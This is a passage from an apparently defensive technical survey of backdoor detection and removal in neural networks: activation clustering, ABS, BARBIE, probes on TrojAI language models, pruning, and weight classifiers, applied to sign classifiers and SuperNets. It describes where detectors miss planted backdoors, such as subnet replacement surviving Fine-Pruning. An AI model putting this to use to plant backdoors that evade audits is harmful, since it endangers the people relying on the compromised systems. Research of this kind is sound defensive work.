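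τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)²

where R(x_i) is the list of activations for the picture, R̄ is the average list for the class, and *v* is the direction of greatest variation, with length 1.

Suppose a class contains nine clean pictures and one poisoned one, and *v* points along a single unit that responds to the sticker. Its activation is 0 on each clean picture and 10 on the poisoned one, so the average activation is 1. Each clean picture scores (0 − 1)² = 1, and the poisoned picture scores (10 − 1)² = 81.

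The user estimates the largest number of poisoned images a class could contain, removes one and a half times that many of the highest-scoring images from every class, and retrains the network. This cleans the data but does not show that there was a backdoor, because the method also removes images from clean classes.

Tran and colleagues proved that a score of this kind can separate nearly all the poisoned examples if

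‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where the μs are the average activations of the two groups, ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ is the largest standard deviation within either group in any direction. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the averages have to be about 7.7 standard deviations apart. At 5% the distance is 11, and at 1% it is 24. The method may still work at shorter distances, but without the guarantee. Attackers may not need many examples. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models that process program code, attacks succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

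In the image experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. One round of removal eliminated every poisoned picture in 20 of 36 attacks on a ResNet classifier. It performed worst on the attack with the lowest success rate (74%), missing 57 of 250 poisoned pictures. It missed at most four in attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time. A weak backdoor therefore seems to leave a fainter trace in the activations. Even in the worst case, retraining reduced the attack success rate to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network.

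Guo and colleagues warn that clean and poisoned examples may not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. But Tran and colleagues removed some single-pixel triggers, so how well the examples separate probably depends on the network and the statistic as well as the trigger.

### When someone alters the weights after training

Both methods assume that the attacker supplies only data and that the user trains the network. Chen and colleagues exclude an attacker who changes the training process or the finished model.

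If an attacker overwrites a path, edits weights or flips a bit in a finished model, the training data contain no triggered pictures. Clustering would still split each class in two, and the spectral method would still discard the highest-scoring pictures, but all the pictures would be clean.

VillainNet, which attacks a chosen configuration of a SuperNet, uses images that contain the trigger in training. But the attacker controls that training and can give the buyer a clean copy of the dataset. If an auditor finds no triggered images, that result therefore applies only to the data the auditor received, which may not be the data used to train the model.

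### Driving single units with ABS

Artificial Brain Stimulation (*ABS*; Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) needs only the model and one clean picture per class. The method sets one unit's activation to different values, holds the other units in its layer fixed, and runs the rest of the network to see how the output changes. The auditor can therefore switch on an inactive unit without knowing the trigger.

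For example, a small sign classifier might have two suspicious units. Unit A has a weight of 0.5 to the output "speed limit". Unit B responds to red borders and has a weight of 0.5 to both "stop" and "yield". The table gives the scores for stop, yield and speed limit, in that order, before and after the auditor raises each unit's activation by 20.

| Picture | Original scores | Unit A raised | Unit B raised |
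|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 8, 2, 1 | 8, 2, 11 | 18, 12, 1 |
| Yield sign | 2, 8, 1 | 2, 8, 11 | 12, 18, 1 |
| Speed-limit sign | 1, 1, 8 | 1, 1, 18 | 11, 11, 8 |

Unit A makes the classifier output "speed limit" on every picture. Unit B has an equally strong effect but divides it between two labels, as would a unit that detects a feature shared by two kinds of sign. ABS therefore ranks units by how much more they raise their top label than their second. The difference is 10 for unit A and 0 for unit B. For each label, ABS uses the smallest rise on any of the pictures, so a unit that controls the output on only some pictures gets a low rank.

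In a deep network, the later layers can make a unit's effect on the output appear only within a certain range of activations. Liu and colleagues give the example of a unit that normally has an activation of 20 but raises the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2 when its activation is near 70. ABS has to try many activation values to find such a peak. Calculating the exact curve of score against activation takes hours for a complex network, so ABS samples it, adding more points where the curve bends.

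A harmless unit that detects a distinctive feature can also raise the score of a single label. To rule this out, ABS applies trigger inversion to the suspicious unit, searching for an input pattern that drives it to the critical value. ABS reports a backdoor only if the pattern also changes the labels the model gives to clean pictures.

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models with seven architectures. In most settings, ABS found more than 90% of the backdoors using one image per class. Neural Cleanse needs more images. For CIFAR-10 triggers that covered 6% of the image, it found about 67% of the backdoors with all 50,000 training images but only 20% with one image per class.

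ABS assumes that the trigger works on pictures of every class and that a single unit can raise the target label's score. If the backdoor needs two units at once, the auditor would have to test pairs of units, and a layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs.

ABS seems well suited to detecting a planted path one channel wide, because the last channel in the path connects strongly to one label. However, its published tests predate subnet replacement, and its final step, finding an input that activates the suspect unit, could fail on such a path, as Neural Cleanse did. An auditor should record any unit that takes over the output, even if ABS cannot find an input that activates it.

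### Comparing whole layers with BARBIE

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, measure how strongly the activations for one class dominate those for another. They take a middle layer and mix the activations *v_b* of class *b* with the activations *v_k* of class *k*:

(1 − β) · v_b + β · v_k

The relative competition score is the smallest share β at which the rest of the network switches its answer from *b* to *k*. In a simplified linear example, *v_b* gives "speed limit" a score of 10 and *v_k* gives "stop" a score of 10, so the answer switches at a β of 0.5. If *v_b* includes a backdoor signal that raises the "speed limit" score to 30, the two scores are equal when 30 × (1 − β) = 10 × β, so the answer switches at a β of 0.75.

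An unusually high score suggests a trigger that overrides every class. An unusually low score can also be suspicious. When a trigger works only on stop signs, the activations for ordinary stop signs are unusually easy to change, because the trigger can change them but not the activations for other signs.

For each class, BARBIE searches directly for middle-layer activations that make the network choose that class, so it needs no pictures. It then searches for a second set that also suppresses the other classes, which makes a backdoor signal more prominent. For 43 kinds of road sign, this gives 1,806 scores. BARBIE compares these scores, and statistics such as their average and spread, with the ranges in known clean models.

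Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE on more than 10,000 models with four datasets and 14 kinds of attack. The table gives the share of backdoored road-sign classifiers that BARBIE and ABS detected. On these models, BARBIE's false alarm rate was 0.3%, and ABS's was between 3% and 6%.

| Trigger | Signs affected | ABS | BARBIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | All classes | 99% | 100% |
| Patch | One class | 65% | 100% |
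| Pattern blended into the picture | All classes | 95% | 98% |
| Pattern blended into the picture | One class | 50% | 100% |
| Photo filter | All classes | 65% | 100% |
| Photo filter | One class | 61% | 100% |

The results for ABS fit its assumption that a trigger affects every class. The drop was even larger on CIFAR-10, from 99% to 8% for a patch. BARBIE also did worse on CIFAR-10 than on road signs, with a detection rate of 84% for a blended pattern that affected one class.

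The figures for rival methods warrant some caution. Zhang and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse detected none of the road-sign models with a patch that affected all classes. In the comparison by Popovic and colleagues, described in the previous section, it detected all models of this kind. The models and thresholds differed, but the gap is so large that neither figure reliably predicts how Neural Cleanse would perform in an audit.

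BARBIE's main practical drawback is that it needs clean reference models. Zhang and colleagues used 60 for each dataset, with the same architecture as the suspect model. When 10% of the reference models had backdoors, BARBIE still detected at least 97% of the backdoored road-sign models, with a false alarm rate of about 2% or less.

Running time also grows quickly with the number of classes. Zhang and colleagues computed the scores for 43 sign classes in about 93 seconds, but *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that BARBIE took more than five hours on a model with 200 classes.

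### Avoiding a class's normal features

A detector that searches for strong activations may find the normal features of a class, such as the digits on a speed-limit sign. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* describes a way to avoid this. The auditor uses a few clean pictures to find the directions of the class's normal features, then makes the detector search at right angles to them, where a sticker's signal is more likely to be. This changes only the quantity the detector optimises, so an auditor can add it to many existing detectors.

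*BAN* (2024) adds adversarial noise (noise chosen to cause errors) to a network's neurons to activate a backdoor. Like ABS, it disturbs the inside of the network, so it doesn't need an image that contains the trigger.

Critical-path detection finds the chain of units that matters most to the network's output for a given picture. An auditor can compare these paths across pictures and look for one that leads to a label through unusual units. A dormant planted path would not be critical on clean pictures, because removing it would not change the output. The comparison is therefore more promising with a candidate trigger from an inversion scan. Ex-Ray, the filter for natural trojans in the previous section, makes a similar comparison.

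### Linear probes when the trigger is known

The task is much easier once the auditor has triggered inputs. Reese and colleagues report experiments with linear probes on 40 language models from the TrojAI programme. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's activations. In these experiments it consisted of a single direction:

w = average activations with the backdoor active − average activations with it inactive

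For a new input with activations *h*, the probe calculates *w* · *h*, and a high value suggests that the backdoor is active. The spectral signatures method is meant to approximate the direction *w* without labels showing which examples are poisoned.

The experimenters trained a probe after every layer for each backdoor. In the best layer, the ROC-AUC averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results makes these figures slightly optimistic. Most probes reached full performance by about the fourth layer of 32, so the signal appeared early and persisted.

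How the attacker trained the backdoor made a large difference. The average was 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger phrase in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

A probe can look successful just because it detects the trigger. To check for this, the experimenters added the last word of the trigger phrase to the clean texts. Probes at the network's input then did no better than guessing, but probes in later layers performed as well as before. An auditor of a sign classifier could use the same control by comparing signs that carry the suspected sticker with signs carrying a harmless sticker of the same size.

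Reese and colleagues also describe an attempt to find a backdoor with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents. The experimenters trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on each of the 12 layers of two question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully".

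The trigger was expected to change the set of active features in the backdoored model. In several layers, texts with and without the trigger shared fewer features in the backdoored model than in the clean one. But the same was true of texts with the harmless word "talkative", so the difference was not due to the trigger. The search found no feature that clearly represented the backdoor, although a test on one backdoored model cannot rule out that such features exist.

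### Single units or a whole layer?

ABS looks for one unit that can control the output. Activation clustering, spectral signatures, BARBIE and linear probes treat all the activations in a layer as one point in a space with one dimension per unit. These methods can sometimes detect a backdoor that changes only one unit, if the change is large enough in the direction they examine.

In a layer with 512 channels whose activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, two ordinary pictures are about √(2 × 512) = 32 apart. If the trigger raises one planted channel by 20, the distance between a clean and a triggered picture becomes √(1,024 + 400), or about 38, a modest increase that could easily be mistaken for normal variation between pictures. Along the planted channel alone, however, the clean and triggered groups are 20 standard deviations apart. That separation is large enough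 for the spectral guarantee to hold if 10% of the pictures contain the trigger, but not if only 1% do.

This fits what Tran and colleagues found. When they compared only the overall size of the activations, clean and poisoned pictures overlapped substantially. The direction in which the activations varied most separated the two much better.

BARBIE might find a narrow path without any triggered pictures, because it can directly increase a planted channel's activation in the middle layer. It doesn't have to search for pixels that activate the path's earlier units, a search that probably hindered Neural Cleanse. This is an inference, because none of the 14 attacks in BARBIE's tests was subnet replacement.

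### Activation baselines in a SuperNet

An auditor of a SuperNet should measure normal activations separately in each configuration. This recommendation is also an inference from how SuperNets work, because the tests of clustering, spectral signatures, ABS and BARBIE all used fixed networks.

A unit adds up more signals when the layer before it is wider. A layer that receives 32 channels has 96 internal channels if it expands them by a factor of 3, and 192 if it expands them by a factor of 6. If each internal channel contributes 0.1 to a unit in the next layer, the unit's total is 9.6 in the narrow configuration and 19.2 in the wide one. An alarm threshold of 15, set on the narrow configuration, would then flag the wide one on every picture, even though neither has a backdoor. Normalisation layers, which rescale activations, can reduce this difference but may not remove it.

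In a stage with two active layers, the second layer's output goes straight to the next stage, but in a stage with four, two more layers process it first. The same channel can therefore affect the network's answer differently at different depths, and the "middle layer" that BARBIE examines is in a different place.

Results from fixed networks also suggest that a backdoor's trace in the activations depends on the architecture. Yu and colleagues plotted the activations of several backdoored CIFAR-10 models. With a blended trigger, clean and triggered images formed separate groups in a ResNet-18 but overlapped in a GoogLeNet. A SuperNet's configurations are more alike than these two networks, so the trace may vary less between them.

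Building baselines from clean models would take a lot of computing time. If BARBIE needed 60 reference models for a SuperNet, as it did for each set of fixed models, and each took 1,000 GPU hours to train, the total would be 60,000 GPU hours. The same 60 would work for every configuration, because a single clean SuperNet contains them all. But a buyer with that much computing power would have little need to download a SuperNet from a supplier.

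ABS compares the effects of units within one model, so it needs no clean reference. The auditor would still have to repeat the comparison in each configuration. VillainNet trains other configurations to ignore the trigger, so a unit that controls the output in the target configuration may have little effect in the others.

If the auditor already has a candidate trigger, they can use each configuration as its own baseline. They run the same signs through the configuration with the candidate and with a harmless patch, then compare the activations. Both runs use the same width and depth, so these would not explain a much larger response to the candidate.

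## Does pruning expose or remove it?

Pruning means disabling some of a network's units, channels or weights and observing what changes. An auditor can use it to test whether suspicious behaviour depends on a few parts of the network, and a developer can leave those parts disabled as a repair.

An auditor who already has a candidate trigger can simply disable one channel at a time and measure clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) each time. Suppose disabling channel 31 lowers the ASR from 98% to 5% while clean accuracy stays at 95%. The triggered behaviour then depends on a channel that contributes almost nothing to reading ordinary signs, as in a confined backdoor. If the ASR falls only when clean accuracy falls too, a natural trojan is more likely, although some planted backdoors also share channels with the normal task.

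An auditor who doesn't have the trigger can't measure the attack success rate (ASR). Pruning methods therefore score each unit using clean images or the model's weights, and units involved in a backdoor should have unusual scores.

### Removing inactive units

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) scores each unit by its average activation on clean pictures. It removes units from the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active, and stops when clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit. It then retrains the network briefly on clean pictures.

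The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work in a layer of 100 channels. In the first backdoor, the channels that recognise the trigger are inactive on clean signs, while in the second, the trigger channel is also active on clean signs.

| Channels removed | Clean accuracy | ASR, first backdoor | ASR, second backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| 60 | 95% | 99% | 99% |
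| 70 | 95% | 55% | 99% |
| 75 | 94% | 6% | 99% |
| 85 | 91% | 4% | 99% |
| 95 | 62% | 3% | 99% |

The first 60 channels pruned do nothing for either task. The next 15 include the first backdoor's trigger channels, so its attack success rate (ASR) collapses while clean accuracy barely changes. After that, pruning removes channels that the classifier needs. The developer sees only the clean accuracy and has to decide when to stop without knowing whether the ASR has fallen. Pruning never reaches the second backdoor because its channel is among the most active.

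Liu and colleagues pruned three backdoored networks, and the attack success rate (ASR) dropped sharply once they had removed 68% to 82% of the units in the layer. When they stopped pruning after a 4% loss of clean accuracy, the ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% in a speech recogniser and from about 99% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector.

Retraining the sign detector without pruning left the attack success rate (ASR) at 92%. Units that are inactive on clean images receive no gradient, so retraining hardly changes their weights. Pruning followed by retraining lowered the ASR to 29% and raised clean accuracy from 84.9% to 87.3%.

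The remaining 29% overstates what was left of the backdoor. The attack gave signs a random wrong label, so any error counted as a success, and the researchers calculated the ASR as

ASR = 1 − (accuracy with trigger / clean accuracy)

By this formula, even Gu and colleagues' clean sign detector would have an ASR of 9%, because its accuracy fell from 90% to 82% when signs had a yellow square on them.

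An attacker who controls training can also make the backdoor share units with the normal task. Against such backdoors, pruning alone failed in all three networks, and pruning with retraining lowered the attack success rate in the sign detector only from 90% to 37%.

### Three later scores

Later methods do not rely on trigger units being inactive. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) looks for units that make the network fragile. It multiplies each unit's weights and bias by numbers close to 1, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean pictures. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under the same treatment, and most of the errors gave the attacker's label even though no picture contained the trigger. An auditor can therefore test for a backdoor by checking whether one label dominates the errors.

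For the repair, Wu and Wang give each unit a mask *m* between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and search for the masks that minimise

α · L(m) + (1 − α) · L\*(m)

Here L is the network's error on clean pictures, L\* is the error after the most harmful small changes to the units, and α sets the balance between the two. A unit gets a low mask if the network can do without it and disturbing it causes errors. The method removes all units whose mask falls below a threshold.

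Channel Lipschitz pruning needs no pictures at all. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reason that a channel that recognises a small trigger must react strongly to a small change in its input. They calculate an approximate upper limit on this reaction from the channel's weights *W*:

σ(W) = the largest possible value of ‖Wz‖ / ‖z‖

where *z* is any non-zero input. They remove a channel if its σ exceeds the layer's average by more than *u* standard deviations. With an average of 2.0, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a *u* of 3, the limit is 2.9, so a channel with a σ of 3.6 would go. In a test network where they knew the trigger, the channels that reacted most to it usually had a high σ. The right threshold depends on the architecture, however. A *u* of 3 to 4 worked for most networks, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9.

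Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, first make the network forget its normal task. The method has three steps:

1. Train the network to make errors on clean pictures until its accuracy is no better than guessing. The weights that serve the backdoor change little, because clean pictures do not activate them.
2. Keep these new weights fixed and learn one mask value for each filter, so as to recover as much clean accuracy as possible.
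3. Go back to the original network and remove the filters whose mask fell close to zero.

The first step also helps detect backdoors. Once the network can no longer do its normal task, it tends to give the attacker's label to every clean picture, and the trigger inversion method Neural Cleanse identifies that target class more easily than it does in the original network.

The table gives each method's own published results. All but those for Fine-Pruning are averages over several attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

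| Method | Score for a unit or channel | Clean pictures needed | ASR before and after | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning, sign detector | Average activation on clean pictures | A validation set | 99% → 29% | +2.4 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | Mask learned under harmful changes to the units | 500 | 97.6% → 1.2% | −1.5 |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | σ, calculated from the weights | None | 98.7% → 2.8% | −0.7 |
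| Reconstructive neuron pruning | Mask learned after forgetting | 500 | 96.3% → 5.0% | −1.4 |

Pruning can repair a network by removing very few of its units. Li and colleagues removed 41 of the roughly 4,800 units in a network backdoored with a simple patch trigger, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.2%.

They also report limitations, two of which matter for cars. The method works poorly when the attacker has poisoned 1% or less of the training data, and it lowers accuracy too much in lightweight networks such as EfficientNet. More clean data did not always help. With 5,000 pictures instead of 500, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% for some triggers that covered the whole picture, perhaps because the method removed filters needed for the normal task.

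### Filters that serve both tasks

Pruning is most effective if each filter serves either the backdoor or the normal task. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, checked this by removing filters from backdoored networks and measuring how the error changed on clean and on triggered pictures. They found four kinds of filter:

| Kind of filter | Effect of removal on the normal task | Effect of removal on the backdoor |
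|---|---|---|
| Clean | Harms it | Little |
| Backdoor | Little | Weakens it |
| Hybrid | Harms it | Weakens it |
| Redundant | Little | Little |

Removing hybrid filters, which serve both the normal task and the backdoor, lowers accuracy, but keeping them preserves part of the backdoor. A filter can contain thousands of weights, so the backdoor may use only some of them.

The same researchers propose a test that needs a small set of clean pictures but no trigger. In a clean network, filters with large weights tend to matter more for accuracy. The test measures this correlation, makes the network forget its normal task, and measures the correlation again. It should stay about as strong in a clean network but weaken in a backdoored one, because filters that serve the backdoor keep large weights while contributing little to the normal task. The result is the second correlation divided by the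 first. For example, a fall from 0.6 to 0.55 gives a ratio of 0.92, which is little cause for concern, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.2 gives a more suspicious ratio of 0.33.

### A backdoor that outlasts the normal task

Developers also prune networks to make them smaller and faster, usually by removing the smallest weights. This does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took networks trained on poisoned data and repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, retraining after each round. Clean accuracy and the attack success rate stayed close to their original values with up to about 90% of the weights removed. A backdoor may therefore still work after a developer prunes a driving model to fit a car's computer.

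Once pruning had removed more than 99% of the weights from a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell to 11.4%, barely better than guessing among ten classes, while the attack success rate was still 94.5%. The remaining subnetwork recognised the trigger and almost nothing else. Recognising one fixed patch probably takes far fewer weights than telling cats from dogs.

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger needs another way to tell when pruning has isolated the backdoor. Chen and colleagues train each pruned network for ten more steps and compare the two versions. They blend the weights of the two versions in different proportions and calculate

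score = highest error of any blend − average error of the two versions

The score should be close to 0 for a clean network. In backdoored networks, it peaked at the sparse subnetwork that best preserved the backdoor.

This subnetwork makes trigger inversion easier. The table compares how well triggers worked when recovered from the full network and from the sparse subnetwork.

| Planted trigger (ResNet-20, CIFAR-10) | ASR of trigger recovered from full network | ASR of trigger recovered from sparse subnetwork |
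|---|---|---|
| Grey square | 71.4% | 91.2% |
| Coloured patch | 48.0% | 99.6% |
| Patch on correctly labelled pictures | 9.6% | 99.8% |

The recovered triggers were also smaller, and the search started from random noise, so it needed no clean pictures. A likely reason is that the sparse subnetwork has lost most of the normal features of birds or cars that could interfere with the search.

The method's main limitation is that it needs the poisoned training data for pruning and retraining. A developer who trained a model on outside data can use it, but someone who bought a finished model usually cannot. It also takes a lot of compute. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, removing 99% of them takes 21 rounds. At 1,000 GPU hours per round, which training a SuperNet often takes, that would be 21,000 GPU hours.

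### Isolating the backdoor without pruning

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *BaDExpert*, isolate the backdoor by retraining a copy of the model on clean pictures with deliberately wrong labels. With a low learning rate, the copy soon loses its normal abilities but still responds to the trigger. The researchers retrain a second copy on correctly labelled pictures, which tends to weaken the backdoor. While the model is in use, they check each of its answers with both copies:

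score = confidence of the correctly retrained copy / confidence of the backdoor copy

Both confidences are for the label the original model chose. Suppose the model labels a stop sign that has a sticker on it as "speed limit". If the correctly retrained copy gives that label a confidence of 0.2 and the backdoor copy gives it 0.9, the score is 0.22, and a low score leads to rejection. For an ordinary stop sign, the confidences might be 0.95 and 0.05, giving a score of 19.

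Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, BaDExpert lowered the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 5.1% and clean accuracy by 0.9 points, using 2,000 clean images. On MobileNetV2, a compact network, its average ROC-AUC was 0.985. BaDExpert leaves the backdoor in place and rejects suspicious inputs, so a car would have to run three networks and have a safe response to a rejected sign. An auditor could also compare the networks' outputs on recorded footage, but this would reveal the backdoor only if the footage contained the trigger.

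Randomized channel shuffling, which Ruisi Cai and colleagues published in 2022, shuffles a trained network's channels and uses the effect on the output to identify the class a backdoor targets. It relies on differences in how channels represent triggers and ordinary features, and needs only a few runs of the network and no clean images.

### Why Fine-Pruning misses a planted path

Subnet replacement attacks a fixed model by overwriting a narrow path in it. Fine-Pruning looks likely to remove this path easily, because the path contributes almost nothing to the output on clean images. The attack's developers tested this on VGG-16 networks by removing up to 95% of the channels in the last convolutional layer and then retraining.

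| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Clean accuracy before and after | ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 93.1% → 73.7% | 100% → 0% |
| Subnet replacement | 92.4% → 70.5% | 97.8% → 99.0% |

The planted path survived a repair that lowered the model's accuracy by 22 points. Only the path's last unit, near the output, has to be inactive on clean pictures. Fine-Pruning ranks the channels of an earlier layer. The planted channel in that layer can be active on every picture, as long as a later layer cancels the constant part of its signal. The channel then behaves like the second backdoor in the invented example. Retraining probably fails because the inactive last unit passes almost no gradient back to the rest of the path.

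Xie and colleagues confirmed the failure on another architecture, ResNet-18, where Fine-Pruning left the attack success rate of subnet replacement at 100%. BaDExpert lowered the rate from 99.9% to 0.4%, and from 100% to 0% in a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. The original model and the backdoor copy both contain the planted path, so they give the same prediction when the trigger appears, whichever channels the path uses.

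In the same comparison, a repair based on Neural Cleanse lowered the ASR of subnet replacement to 1.2%. This conflicts with the earlier test on VGG-16, in which Neural Cleanse recovered bird-like patterns instead of the trigger. Whether trigger inversion works on a planted path may therefore depend on the model and the trigger. The papers that introduced the three later pruning methods include no tests of them on subnet replacement.

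### How well do published results hold up?

Four research groups tested Fine-Pruning on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and all four also tested adversarial neuron pruning. The table gives the average ASR that remained after each defense in each group's main comparison. Xie and colleagues did not include adversarial neuron pruning in theirs. The groups used different sets of attacks, so their results should vary somewhat.

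| Tested by | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning | The group's own new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | 21% | 1% | Adversarial neuron pruning |
| Zheng and colleagues | 39% | 18% | 3% |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | 56% | 14% | 5% |
| Xie and colleagues | 65% | – | 5% |

In these comparisons, each group's own method did best, and the older methods did worse than in the tests by Wu and Wang. Most of the 18% for adversarial neuron pruning came from a single attack in which every class had a different target label. Without that attack, the average would be 7%. But even against the same kind of attack, a *BadNets*-style patch, the ASR after Fine-Pruning ranged from 3% to 100%. The result clearly depends on choices such as how many units to remove and how long to retrain, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell whether those choices were good.

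Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that more than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on the much harder ImageNet-1K. Only 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence.

They then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average ASR after BaDExpert was between 67% and 99%, depending on how much of the data the attacker had poisoned. Trap and Replace, the training method that draws a backdoor into a replaceable subnetwork, left an ASR of about 7% in one convolutional network but 51% in a transformer. On ImageNet-1K, only one defence combined a low ASR with useful clean accuracy, but developers must apply it before training, so it cannot help the buyer of a finished model.

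Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they say probably underestimates some of the defences. They did not rerun any of the four pruning methods. Their results still give good reason not to expect the CIFAR-10 figures to carry over to a driving model, because the ASR varied considerably for more than half of the defences even when they repeated the same experiment ten times.

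Writing about the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues similarly conclude that completely removing a backdoor from a model remains an unsolved problem. Even a small remaining attack success rate can matter on the road. If the rate is 5% and 1,000 cars pass a marked stop sign, about 50 will misread it. Pruning can reduce the risk while a developer prepares a replacement, but a model trained from trusted data is safer than a repaired one. The developer should also keep an unpruned copy, because pruning may destroy evidence of how the backdoor worked.

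### Pruning a SuperNet

None of these studies pruned a backdoored SuperNet, so their results for fixed networks do not show how well pruning would work against VillainNet, which attacks a chosen configuration. The weakness of reconstructive neuron pruning in lightweight networks is particularly concerning because one SuperNet in the VillainNet experiments was based on the compact MobileNetV3.

Shared weights also complicate pruning. In the 96-channel layer described earlier, the small configuration uses the first 48 channels. Disabling channel 70 changes only configurations that use more than 70 channels, but disabling channel 10 changes all of them. A channel that is redundant in the large configuration may be essential in the small one, which has fewer other channels to compensate for its loss.

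Pruning could make a backdoor work in a configuration where it previously did not. Suppose the attacker targeted the smallest configuration, and channel 10 adds 20 to the score for "speed limit" when it detects the trigger. The large configuration also uses channel 10, but its channel 70 has been trained to subtract 20, so it still classifies the sign as "stop". Fine-Pruning might disable channel 70 because it is inactive on clean signs. The 20 points from channel 10 would then no longer be canceled. This is only a possibility, but it is a reason to retest configurations after pruning, even if they looked clean before.

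After any change to shared weights, the auditor should therefore measure clean accuracy again in every configuration the scheduler can select. If a candidate trigger is available, the auditor should also measure the ASR again in each configuration. Testing 1,000 signs with and without the trigger in 12 configurations takes 24,000 classifications. Without a candidate trigger, the auditor would have to repeat the scans.

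A developer could avoid some of these side effects by storing a separate list of disabled channels for each configuration and applying it only when that configuration runs. The shared weights would stay the same, so pruning one configuration would not affect the others. Retraining after pruning would still change the shared weights unless the developer stored a separate copy of them for the repaired configuration, which would lose part of the memory savings that a SuperNet offers.

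Like activation baselines, the scores have to be calculated separately for each configuration. Channel Lipschitz pruning is by far the fastest option, taking Zheng and colleagues 2.9 seconds on an ordinary processor for a ResNet-18. At that speed, scoring 243 configurations would take 12 minutes, and all 59,049 about two days.

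## Can the weights alone reveal tampering?

Most backdoors leave some trace in the weights, even if no test image activates them. Inspecting the weights needs no trigger and can be very fast, as in channel Lipschitz pruning. It also suits a SuperNet, because one file holds the weights of every configuration and the auditor does not have to guess which one the attacker targeted. But a file of several million numbers looks much the same with or without a backdoor, so the auditor needs something to compare it with.

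### Classifiers trained on other models

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones, using each weight as an input feature. They used models already known to be clean or backdoored, mostly from the TrojAI contests.

A backdoored model has to react strongly to a small trigger, so one might expect its weights to be larger. In a set of TrojAI image classifiers, however, the average size of the weights was no better than guessing. A classifier that used the size of each block of weights separately got 64% of the models right, so the weights did contain some information about the backdoor. The full method has four steps:

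1. If all the models started from the same pretrained model, subtract its weights, so that only the changes from later training remain.
2. Divide each block of weights by its standard deviation, which puts all blocks on the same scale.
3. Keep the 25 blocks that best separate the two groups, then the 1,000 most informative weights within them.
4. Combine these weights into a probability that the model has a backdoor.

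The score for a single weight is |ROC-AUC − 0.5|. A weight with a ROC-AUC of 0.9 is usually higher in backdoored models, and one with 0.1 is usually lower. Both are equally useful and score 0.4.

Reese and colleagues describe a similar TrojAI detector that summarises each layer or channel by statistics such as its smallest, largest and average weight, then trains a classifier on them. The table gives the ROC-AUC of both methods and of the best competing entry that Huster and colleagues list.

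| TrojAI round | Linear classification | Weight statistics | Best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, first round | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| Object detection, second round | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agents trained by reward, first round | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Agents trained by reward, second round | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

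An earlier weight-based method from *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (Hossain and Oates, 2022) reached 0.89 on object detectors from TrojAI.

In the September 2022 round, linear classification clearly beat trigger inversion, whose best result was 0.86. But linear classification did no better than guessing in the second object detection round, where the hidden models and their triggers differed from those used for practice. An auditor is likely to face the same problem, since a real attacker has no reason to choose a trigger from the auditor's collection. The method can still work on a new trigger. In small models that classify clothing, Huster and colleagues trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on another, with a ROC-AUC between 0.83 and 1.00.

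Those results depended on sorting the weights first. The order of units in a layer is arbitrary, so one network may have the weights 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5 where an equivalent network has 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1. Sorting gives −0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for both. For German road-sign classifiers that started from random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. Sorting can make detection worse when all the models started from the same pretrained network, because their units are already in a similar order. In one such group, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

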